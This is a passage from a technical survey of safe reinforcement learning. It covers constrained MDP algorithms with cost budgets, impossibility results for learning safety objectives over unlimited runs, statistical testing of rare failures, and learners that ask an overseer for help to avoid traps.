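For the grid with H = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁴⁵ episodes. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning a trial. Kitamura and colleagues do not know whether the problem itself requires this rate or whether the rate results only from their method of proof.

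In their experiment on a randomly generated process with 30 states and three actions, the algorithm soon settled on an optimal policy, while an earlier method oscillated. They plot a single run and report similar results with other random seeds. The algorithm may still exceed the budget while it explores, and they leave preventing this to future work.

### Staying within the budget from the first episode

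A third guarantee applies during learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses must have an expected cost of at most b. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, achieve this with the OptPess-LP algorithm. The designer supplies a baseline policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰, which must be below b. The algorithm does not need to know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities in advance.

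Before each episode, it takes these steps:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from the data so far. For a pair with n visits at a given step of the episode, compute an uncertainty β = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). For an untried pair, use n = 1.
2. Raise each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β. This pessimistic figure allows for errors in the transition probabilities as well as in the cost itself.
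3. Raise each estimated reward by a larger multiple of β, which grows as b − c⁰ shrinks. This optimistic figure encourages the learner to try pairs it knows little about.
4. Compute the baseline's pessimistic cost. If it is at least halfway from c⁰ to b, run the baseline for this episode.
5. Otherwise, consider all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most b, and use a linear program to find the one with the highest optimistic reward. Run that policy.

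The guarantee holds because, with high probability, a policy's true cost is no higher than its pessimistic estimate. Pessimism might exclude the best policy at first, so the reward bonus must be large enough to make up for this. Otherwise, the learner might settle for a policy already known to be safe.

Suppose the robot plans a million trips with δ = 0.05, and its baseline is the detour, with c⁰ = 0. Then Z is about 20.3. The detour's pessimistic cost is 2√(20.3/n), which falls below the halfway point of 0.05 only after about 32,400 trips, so the robot always takes the detour until then.

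At that point, the untried shortcut has a pessimistic cost of about 9, although no trip can cost more than 1. The program therefore allows the robot to take it with probability only 0.6%. The true expected cost of this policy is about 0.003, far below the budget of 0.1. After 10,000 tries of the shortcut and 100,000 of the detour, the permitted probability is about 13%, and it approaches the optimal 20% as the estimates improve.

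Without logarithms, and apart from a term that does not grow with the number of episodes K, the regret of OptPess-LP is

H³√(S³AK) / (b − c⁰).

For the grid with H = 10 and a baseline margin of 0.1, the average regret per episode falls to 0.1 after about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes. DOPE, a 2022 algorithm by Bura and colleagues, combines optimism and pessimism in a similar way. According to Liu, Li and Yang, its bound is smaller by a factor of √S, which reduces the number of episodes to 2.5 × 10¹³.

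The guarantee depends on the baseline staying within budget. If the detour actually caused 0.2 scrapes per trip, the robot would exceed its budget from the first trip. More data would not help, because the detour's pessimistic cost would be very unlikely to fall below 0.05, so the algorithm would keep running the detour.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give an algorithm for a learner that knows of no safe policy but knows the cost c⁰ that some safe policy achieves. Its total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes, but that constant can be very large. For the grid with the same margin, the constant's leading term is about 6 × 10¹¹, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a single episode can exceed the budget by at most 10. The total is also a net sum, so episodes under budget offset those over it.

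### Exploring with a weighted coin

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend zero violation to learners with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. The designer gives each goal a weight, and the learner looks for the policy within the budget that best balances the goals under those weights. Their algorithm, CSTRL, can also limit the expected cost at individual steps instead of over the whole episode. The measure of violation counts only the amount by which cost exceeds the limit.

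CSTRL again needs a baseline with a known cost c⁰ below b, but it uses it differently. Before each episode, it constructs a candidate policy that would be within the budget if costs were as low as the data allow. It then calculates a pessimistic cost u for the candidate. If u is above b, it runs the baseline with probability

(u − b)/(u − c⁰)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost of this coin toss is then at most b.

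On the robot's first trip, CSTRL assumes the highest possible cost, u = 1. It takes the detour with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses a route at random, so it can try the shortcut immediately, whereas OptPess-LP waits for more than 32,000 trips. When the coin toss selects the candidate policy, the robot follows it for the whole episode, even if the candidate's expected cost is above the budget. The claim that every executed policy is safe is therefore true only if the coin toss counts as part of the policy.

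CSTRL averages the state-action frequencies of all the policies it ran and returns one policy with the averaged frequencies. This final policy is also within the budget and does not require that toss.

Li and colleagues also relax the assumptions about what the designer knows. If the baseline's cost is unknown, the learner first runs the baseline repeatedly to measure it, and the zero-violation guarantee still holds. In the robot example, with a million trips and a true margin of 0.1, this measurement takes at most about 14,600 trips. If the learner knows no safe policy, it must first search for one. It may exceed the budget during the search, but the total excess stays below a constant and, with high probability, every later policy is within the budget.

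The table compares the bounds for the 25-square grid, with ε = 0.1, every safety margin equal to 0.1, and either γ = 0.9 or H = 10. For OptPess-LP, the rate is the number of episodes until the average regret is at most ε. For CSTRL, it is the number of episodes until the returned policy is within ε of optimal when there is only one goal.

| Promise | Method | Rate, without logarithms | 25-square grid |
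|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy nearly within budget | Vaswani and colleagues, simulator | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 10⁷ samples |
| Final policy nearly within budget | Liu, Li and Yang, online | SAH³/ε² | 10⁷ episodes |
| Final policy strictly within budget | Vaswani and colleagues, simulator | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵ζ²) | 10¹¹ samples |
| Final policy strictly within budget | Liu, Li and Yang, online | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | 10¹¹ episodes |
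| Few episodes above budget by more than ε, for every ε | Kitamura and colleagues | S^3.5 A²H²⁵/(ε⁷ζ⁷) | 10⁴⁵ episodes |
| Every policy within budget | OptPess-LP | S³AH⁶/(ε²(b − c⁰)²) | 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes |
| Every policy within budget | CSTRL | S³AH¹⁰/(ε²(b − c⁰)⁴) | 6 × 10²⁰ episodes |

These are worst-case upper bounds, and only the first four have matching lower bounds. The large figures for OptPess-LP and CSTRL therefore do not show how much harder learning becomes when the agent must be safe while it learns.

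### Exploring before choosing a goal

A designer may want to collect data once and decide later what the learner should aim for. In reward-free exploration, the learner gathers enough data to plan for any reward function supplied afterwards. Li and colleagues give a safe algorithm for a closely related problem, in which the learner observes the reward for each goal while it explores but does not yet know how the designer will weight the goals.

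During exploration, the algorithm replaces the reward with a measure of its own uncertainty, so it favours pairs it has rarely visited. The same coin toss keeps every policy within the budget. After exploration, the algorithm can compute a safe policy for any set of weights without interacting further with the environment.

This flexibility multiplies the exploration term of the error bound by H√S. On the grid, that factor is 50, so the learner needs about 2,500 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the costs and the budget stay fixed. If the designer later decides that some other outcome is unsafe, the old data may not show how to avoid it.

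### Larger state spaces

All the rates in the table grow with the number of states. When rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a few features, a learner can use those features to estimate the cost of a state-action pair it has never tried. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that a 2021 algorithm by Ding and colleagues has regret and summed violation of about dH³√K each, where d is the number of features. With d = H = 10, the average regret and average violation both fall to about 0.1 per episode after 10¹⁰ episodes, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm may exceed the budget while it learns.

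*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani and colleagues, 2021) also studies linear features. Liu, Li and Yang note that this approach assumes a known safe action in every state. The learner can then always fall back on a safe action, but these actions are hard to specify when there are too many states to list. The designer would need a general rule and would have to be sure that it is safe in every state. A rule such as "brake" would not qualify, because braking on a railway crossing is unsafe.

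*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the distinction between relaxed and strict feasibility to linear features, but it assumes a simulator. SBSRL, the algorithm by Vignola and colleagues for continuous states, also keeps every policy used during learning within an expected-cost budget.

### What an expected-cost limit permits

A budget on expected cost does not forbid any action outright. Suppose jumping into the pit has a cost of 1, the baseline is to stay, and the budget is 0.1 per episode. A learner may then jump in one episode out of ten and still satisfy the zero-violation guarantee, whereas ASE would never jump.

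If the limit is 0.01 expected unsafe events per episode, a learner that meets it in every episode can still cause about 10,000 unsafe events in a million episodes. That many may be acceptable if the events are scraped walls, but not if they are serious injuries.

The designer can choose a smaller budget, but this makes strict feasibility harder. Costs cannot be negative, so the Slater gap ζ cannot exceed the budget. Even if the safest policy has no cost, a budget of 0.01 raises the online bound for the grid to 10¹³ episodes. A learner that used its full budget throughout those episodes would cause 10¹¹ unsafe events before it finished learning.

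A budget of 0.000001, or one expected event per million episodes, would raise the bound to 10²¹ episodes. With a budget of zero, ζ is also zero and the bound is infinite.

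## Promises never to reach an unsafe state, and tests for rare failures

A cost budget of zero amounts to a ban on entering unsafe states. If the ban applies to a run of unlimited length, no fixed amount of data is enough to learn a policy that obeys it, even when such a policy exists and the learner can practise in a simulator. This is because some dangers are very unlikely at each step but certain to occur eventually.

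### Two brakes

A robot on a slope above a river must apply one of two brakes at every step. One brake always holds. The other slips with probability p > 0 each time, and if it slips, the robot rolls into the river. If the robot always uses the first brake, it stays safe forever with probability 1. If it always uses the second, it stays safe for t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, which falls to 0 as t grows, so the probability that it stays safe forever is 0.

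The brakes behave identically until the faulty one slips. The chance that N tries include no slip is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and a learner that has seen no slip can only guess. However it guesses, it will be wrong at least half the time either when the left brake is faulty or when the right one is. To keep its chance of choosing the wrong brake to at most δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

tries, or about 2.3/p when δ = 0.05. That is 2,300 tries if the faulty brake slips once in 1,000 and 2.3 million if it slips once in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no number of tries is enough for every pair of brakes.

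*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this bound for a similar pair of environments, in which one action occasionally leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The bound holds even for a learner with a generative model, because a simulator does not make the rare event more frequent. A real robot without resets would be worse off, since it could identify the faulty brake only by rolling into the river.

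Discounting can make the loss from a rare failure too small to count as a mistake. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins outside the river, with γ = 0.9. Using a brake that slips once in 1,000 tries has a value of 9.91, compared with 10 for the sound brake. The difference is less than ε = 0.1, so using the faulty brake never counts as a mistake, although the robot is certain to roll into the river eventually.

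Discounted values also change little when the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong, which is why R-MAX can stop collecting data after m visits. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that safety over an unlimited run lacks this robustness. In its example, a model can be arbitrarily close to the true environment, yet the model's best policy is certain to break the safety rule in the true environment.

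### Which objectives a learner can learn

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every objective in linear temporal logic, a formal language that describes sequences of states by combining facts about single states with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The value of a policy is the probability that an infinite run satisfies the objective. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, using a number of samples polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and 1/δ.

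They prove that a statement is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it.

| Objective | Example | What a finite part of a run can settle | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The robot stays dry for 100 steps | Success and failure | Yes |
| Always | A balanced pole never falls | Failure only | No |
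| Eventually | A car reaches a hilltop | Success only | No |
| Eventually always | A pendulum swings up and then stays up | Neither | No |

For every statement that is not finitary, there is an infinite run in which no finite number of steps settles whether the statement is true. For example, a robot that has stayed out of the river for a million steps may still roll into it on the next one. Yang and colleagues turn such a run into an environment that repeats the undecided part and leaves it only with probability p. The learner then faces the same choice as in the brakes example and needs at least as many samples.

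They also tested several published algorithms while lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples as p fell, which is consistent with the theorem. For a 90% chance of success, the theorem's lower bound rises from about 15 to 1,600 samples over that range.

Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result, counting mistakes in a way closer to Kakade's. Their learner outputs a new policy after every sample, and the guarantee limits how many of these policies may be more than ε worse than the best one. They prove that no algorithm can meet such a guarantee for safety statements, even if the limit grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states and actions.

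The brakes illustrate the proof. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to produce at most 1,000 bad policies, with probability at least 0.9, whichever brake is faulty. If the faulty brake slips once in 20,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that the first 2,001 samples contain no slip. The algorithm then receives the same data whether the left or the right brake is faulty. No policy is near-optimal in both cases, so at least 1,001 of the first 2,001 policies must be bad in at least one of them. No run with this data can therefore stay within the limit in both cases. But the guarantee requires at least 80% of these runs to stay within it when the left brake is faulty, and at least 80% when the right one is, which is impossible because the two groups would have to share some runs.

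According to Alur and colleagues, a modified proof covers "eventually" objectives. The result also extends to long-run average reward, because a designer can write a safety rule as an average-reward problem. E³ avoids this obstacle because its average-reward bound grows with the mixing time.

### What restores learnability

The most direct remedy is a finite horizon, where the robot has to stay dry for only H steps, with a failure probability of at most ε. A brake that slips less often than about ε/H per step is good enough, so the learner only has to detect brakes that slip more often. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and detecting a slip rate that low takes at least 230,000 tries at δ = 0.05.

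The promise covers only the first H steps, and the risk builds up if the robot continues past them. Making the horizon 100 times longer while keeping the total risk at 1% multiplies the number of tries by 100.

Discounting with γ = 0.9 weights later rewards as if the run had a 10% chance of ending after each step. This can change which policy looks best. Suppose the robot can either rely on a brake that slips once in 1,000 tries or cross a bridge that has a 10% chance of collapsing but leads to permanently safe ground. The robot stays dry forever with probability 0.9 if it crosses and 0 if it relies on the brake. With the same rewards as before, crossing is worth 9.1 and relying on the brake is worth 9.9, so a learner that maximizes discounted reward relies on the brake.

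The learner would cross only if γ were above about 0.991. If the brake slipped once in a million tries, γ would have to be above 0.99999. Alur and colleagues describe the same difficulty in methods that translate temporal logic into discounted rewards. Some discount factor is always high enough, but finding it requires knowing the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these relaxed objectives are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting, but do not prove it.

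A designer can instead exclude very rare slips by assuming a minimum transition probability, as ASE does. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption in 2014, and Ashok and colleagues did so in 2019. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 tries without a slip are enough to accept a brake as sound with 95% confidence. But no finite amount of data can confirm this minimum. A brake that slips once in a million tries would pass the 3,000-try test 99.7% of the time.

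The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can also stop at a time limit and report how far its policy might be from the best one. Yang and colleagues note that the reported gap may be 1, which guarantees nothing because the values are probabilities.

Fu and Topcu assumed in 2014 that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. That knowledge would settle the case of the brakes immediately, since only one of them can slip, but it is not always enough. Suppose both actions usually leave the robot where it is. On the rare occasions when the robot moves, one action takes it to a garage 90% of the time and to the river 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Both actions have the same possible outcomes, so the learner still has to wait for those rare moves to find out which action is better. As Yang and colleagues point out, Fu and Topcu's bound also depends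 on the time the process takes to reach a steady state, which is usually unknown.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* presents a model-based algorithm that does not use discounting. Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that any valid bound for such an algorithm must depend on some property of the environment besides its numbers of states and actions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm* lists a generative model as the assumption behind a 2022 algorithm by Voloshin and colleagues, but this assumption cannot be enough by itself, because Yang and colleagues' lower bound holds even when the learner has a generative model.

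### The rule of three

Testing a finished policy is easier than learning one because the tester doesn't have to compare actions. A tester can bound the chance of failure in a run of fixed length, but cannot certify from data alone that a policy will never fail in an unlimited run, since a policy that fails once in a billion steps will almost always pass a test of ordinary length.

Suppose a policy fails in each run with an unknown probability q, and the tester observes n independent runs without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 0.05:

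(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to show the same one-in-a-million limit.

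Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many runs, because ln(1,000) replaces ln(20). Reducing the certified failure rate by a factor of 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many runs.

The 95% refers to the testing procedure. A policy whose true failure rate is exactly 3/n still has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such policies and releases any that pass, the chance of releasing at least one is 64%. A developer who changes a policy after a test has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

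### Safe steps and safe runs

A failure rate that sounds low per step may be high over a whole run. If a policy fails with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step, its chance of failing at least once in a million steps is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance of a failure during a million-step run below 1%, the failure rate per step must be about 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, certifying that rate takes about 300 million steps without a failure, or 300 times the length of the run. The ratio holds for any run length, so a machine that will operate for ten years needs 3,000 machine-years of testing without a failure.

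Counting steps also assumes that each step is an independent test with the same risk. That assumption would be wrong for a brake that wears out after 500,000 steps. A thousand tests of 300,000 steps each would provide the required 300 million clean steps without ever reaching the point where the brake wears out. The tester would need runs longer than 500,000 steps to detect that failure.

### "Probably approximately safe" policies

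In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) apply this kind of sampling to policies trained with deep reinforcement learning. They run a trained policy N times and label each whole path safe or unsafe. Labeling whole paths lets them include rules that no single state can break, such as a limit on average speed. They then calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

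Their method also maps where the policy is safe. A neural network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and a linear function of those numbers, called a barrier certificate, separates states that appear safe from the rest. The method uses two certificates, one with a strict boundary and one with a looser boundary. States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", and a second phase of training starts the policy from situations likely to lead there. The method then repeats the tests on the improved policy.

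Prashant and Easwaran tried the method on two simulated tasks, Ant (a walking robot) and CartPole (a pole balanced on a cart), using 1,000 paths and δ = 0.001.

| Task | Bounds after first phase | Bounds after second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

The second phase narrowed the bounds considerably, and by more than the same amount of ordinary training did. But the final upper bounds on the violation rate were still 15% to 18% of runs. Even 1,000 runs without a violation could not have certified a rate below about 0.7% at this level of confidence.

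There is also a problem with the formula behind these figures. With k violations and d parameters in the certificate, Prashant and Easwaran calculate the bound as

(1/N) × [k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))].

For k = 0 and d = 1, the simplified formula gives zero, which would mean that a single clean run proved a policy perfectly safe. The theorem it is derived from gives the correct requirement in this case, (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. The simplified formula is therefore too optimistic, and the published bounds may be too low.

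The guarantee assumes that the sampled paths represent those the policy will follow in use. This assumption is often the hardest to satisfy, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. Suppose a delivery robot completes three million test runs in dry weather without failing, but fails in 1 of every 100 runs in the rain, and 1% of its runs in use will be in the rain. Its failure rate in use is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the certified rate. More clean tests in dry weather would make the certificate more misleading, because they would lower the certified rate without changing how often the robot fails in use.

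The bound applies to the finished policy and does not limit violations during training. The second phase may increase them, because it steers the policy towards tentatively unsafe states to find weaknesses. This is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous on a real machine.

### Limiting the worst outcomes while planning

Some planners estimate risk each time they choose an action instead of certifying a finished policy. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, called roll-outs, from the current state and builds a tree of the actions and outcomes it has tried. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) adds a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes.

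An expected-cost budget of 1 permits a plan with a 1% chance of a crash costing 100 and no other cost. At α = 0.9, the plan's CVaR is the average cost over the worst 10% of outcomes, which is 10. At α = 0.99, it is the average over the worst 1%, which are all crashes, so it equals 100. A CVaR limit of 1 would rule out the plan at either level, but at α = 0.9 it would still allow a 0.1% chance of the same crash.

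The first of their two algorithms, CVaR-MCTS, estimates this quantity from the roll-outs and penalises actions that exceed the limit. If the estimate is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once every internal node of the tree has at least

4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

visits, where K is the number of separate cost limits. With K = 1, α = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 148,000 visits per node. At α = 0.99, it is 14.8 million, because far fewer roll-outs fall in the tail.

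Even these figures apply only when the total cost is between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues limit the cost to 1 at each step, so the total over their 20-step driving tasks could reach 20. Standard sampling inequalities would then require 400 times as many visits.

The roll-outs may also come from an inaccurate model. The second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR that shrinks as a state receives more visits. If the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, the true CVaR is too, with probability at least

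1 − 2/T² − 2exp(−2ε₀²),

where T is the number of roll-outs and ε₀ is the assumed initial error of the model. For large T, the guaranteed probability is 73% with ε₀ = 1 and 99.9% with ε₀ = 2. The designer has to choose ε₀, and the guarantee covers only environments within the resulting margin of the model.

In a simulated highway task, W-MCTS had a CVaR of 0.24 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.70 for ordinary tree search, and earned about twice the reward. Zhang and colleagues did not use a known value of ε₀ in their experiments, so the results do not test the guarantee as stated. They also acknowledge that CVaR-MCTS may temporarily exceed its limit early in exploration or when the environment changes.

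Their limit applies to each planning window separately, so it does not cap the risk over a whole journey. The same is true of the safety level for Moldovan and Abbeel's rover.

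## Asking an overseer for help

A learner can find out without jumping that a jump ends in a pit, if it can ask someone who already knows. A competent overseer would stay in the pit environment and jump in the summit environment, so one answer tells the learner which of the two it is in, even though they look identical until somebody acts.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) mentions a rule for simple cases that needs almost no theory. The learner takes only actions that the overseer has already taken in the same state. If the overseer always acts the same way in a given state, the learner asks at most once per state, or 25 times on the grid of 25 squares, however long the run lasts. But the learner never does better than the overseer, and if its states never repeat exactly, it never stops asking.

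### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy keeps the finite list of states but lets the learner surpass its overseer, called the advisor. The learner has a single run with no resets. On any step it can delegate the choice of action to the advisor, and it then sees both the action and the result. The designer supplies a list of N hypotheses, one of them true, and each describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

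The advisor must meet two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and it takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some ε. (This ε is not a shortfall in value.)

The learner then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and plan to follow its optimal policy.
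2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action here under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs after each observation, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In Kosoy's two-state example, the advisor always takes action a in one environment and action b in the other. Neither action passes the check at first, so the learner delegates to the advisor. The advisor takes a, which rules out the other environment, and the learner never needs to ask again.

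The theorem compares the learner with the optimal policy from the beginning of the run, so regret includes the full loss from entering a trap. Regret, as a fraction of the maximum value, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Dividing 1 − γ by 10,000 makes the planning window 10,000 times longer, but multiplies the number of delegations by only ten and divides the regret bound by ten.

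The learner can do better than its advisor because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from its own observations which of those are best. If every action is safe, even an advisor that chooses at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and a learner that always delegated to this advisor would collect poor rewards.

The bound is loose. One question solved the two-state example, but with ε = 0.1, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only when 1 − γ is less than about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The bound also grows as N^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. With small probability, unlucky observations make the learner discard the true hypothesis, and the safety check then no longer protects it.

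### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no list of states. Its environment may depend on the whole history, as long as it belongs to a countable set of models, which can include every computable one. The agent ranks these models by the probability it assigns them and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the selected models.

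Suppose β = 0.95, the agent assigns 90% probability to the summit and 10% to the pit, and values are scaled to a maximum of 1. The summit alone does not cover 95%, so the pit stays in the set. Jumping is worth 0 in the worst case and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent does not jump. If the pit's probability were 4%, the agent would ignore it and jump.

To decide whether to ask its overseer, called the mentor, for help, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks for help if that mentor would do better in that environment than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. If it draws the summit and a mentor who jumps, the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it then asks for help one time in five. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always asks for help.

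Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help goes to zero, and that in the limit the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's. Both values are measured from the agent's current history, so an agent already in a trap would satisfy this guarantee, just as it would satisfy the PAC-MDP definition.

A separate theorem deals with safety. For any event E that has never happened, and that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

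(1 − β) / (c_E × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The constant c_E is the relative probability of a twin model that agrees with the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. No observation can rule out the twin before E occurs. While it remains in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. An untested twin made the PAC-MDP learner jump, and here it holds the agent back.

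The designer does not have to describe the event or recognise it when it happens. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. With w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, a 1% limit requires β = 0.9999999. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its initial probability, an event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model gains probability and w rises. This leaves c_E unchanged, because the true model and its twin make the same predictions throughout.

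The agent avoids causing any unprecedented event that the theorem covers, whether welcome or disastrous. The theorem stops applying to an event once the mentor has caused it. For example, if the mentor runs a red light while driving, the theorem no longer protects against the agent running one.

The theorem also does not prevent the agent from bringing an event close to happening. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to favour heads, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that an outside observer will eventually be 99% certain that the coin is not fair, whatever the value of β. Yet a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never causes a new event itself. If both results cover the same event, the agent's choices must bring the observer close to 99% certainty before a toss by the mentor convinces them.

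These results are asymptotic, so they do not give the number of questions the agent asks. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

### Relying on a similar situation

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces beliefs about the whole environment with a measure of distance between situations. Each situation is a point with n coordinates, and situations need not repeat. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The learner never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

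Regret here is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's, with both facing the same situations. The total has to approach zero as T grows, not just the average per step. The central assumption, local generalization, is that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where μ is the payoff, π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. In words, what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one as what the mentor would do there.

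Suppose a robot reaches a ledge with a drop of 30 cm. It can jump or walk round, and it has never jumped from that height. It treats an action as familiar if it has seen the mentor take it at a drop within 1 cm of the current one, and L is 0.01 per centimetre. If it predicts that the mentor would jump here, and it has seen the mentor jump from 29.5 cm, it jumps. Even if the prediction is wrong, jumping adds at most 0.005 to the risk of a fatal fall.

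If the nearest jump the robot has seen was from 25 cm, it asks the mentor for help. The mentor walks round, and the robot does the same. If the robot later meets a drop of 30.2 cm and again predicts a jump, it has to ask again, because the earlier answer was an example of walking round, not of jumping.

The predictions come from a standard online learning method that gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's answers. The learner also asks the mentor on a small random fraction of steps to check these predictions. The predictor therefore keeps the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

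The robot asks most of its questions either as random checks or because a situation is unfamiliar. If ledges are between 0 and 100 cm high, it can collect only about 100 examples of jumping whose heights are more than 1 cm apart, however long the run lasts. It may ask repeatedly about nearly the same height, but only when its prediction was wrong, and wrong predictions are rare. This is why the number of questions can grow more slowly than time. If each situation is described by two measurements instead of one, covering the space takes about 10,000 examples, and with ten measurements it takes about 10²⁰.

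Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that similarity alone is not enough to keep a learner safe. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 100,000 sections, ten million steps and 10,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the learner guesses in them and makes about 4.5 million mistakes. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being fatal. The mentor is certain to survive, but the learner's chance of surviving all its mistakes is about 1 in 77,000.

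The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "jump if the drop is below some height" have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that these threshold rules do not meet.

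### From survival to reward

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to Markov decision processes with traps, where the learner's actions determine which situations it faces. They define regret as the gap between the learner's total reward and what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state, so it includes the loss when the learner enters a trap that the mentor avoids.

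Without logarithms and constants, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With one measurement (n = 1) and a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With ten measurements, it is more than half of the million steps, and the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large.

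The proof shows a trade-off between asking for help and risk. With n = 1, a million steps, L = 1 and a class of VC dimension 1, the random checks leave about 330 wrong predictions, again ignoring constants. The familiarity threshold is 0.001, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.33. Over 10¹² steps, there are about 21,000 mistakes, but the threshold is 0.000001, so the total is at most about 0.02. The risk falls because a learner that plans for a longer run uses a stricter threshold from the start, but it also asks about a billion questions.

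Any of these mistakes might take the learner to states the mentor would never have entered, where it could lose up to one unit of reward on each of the T steps. Most of the regret bound is therefore the total risk multiplied by T, which is a third of the maximum reward after a million steps and 2% after 10¹² steps.

| Model | What the overseer must be like | Compared with | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
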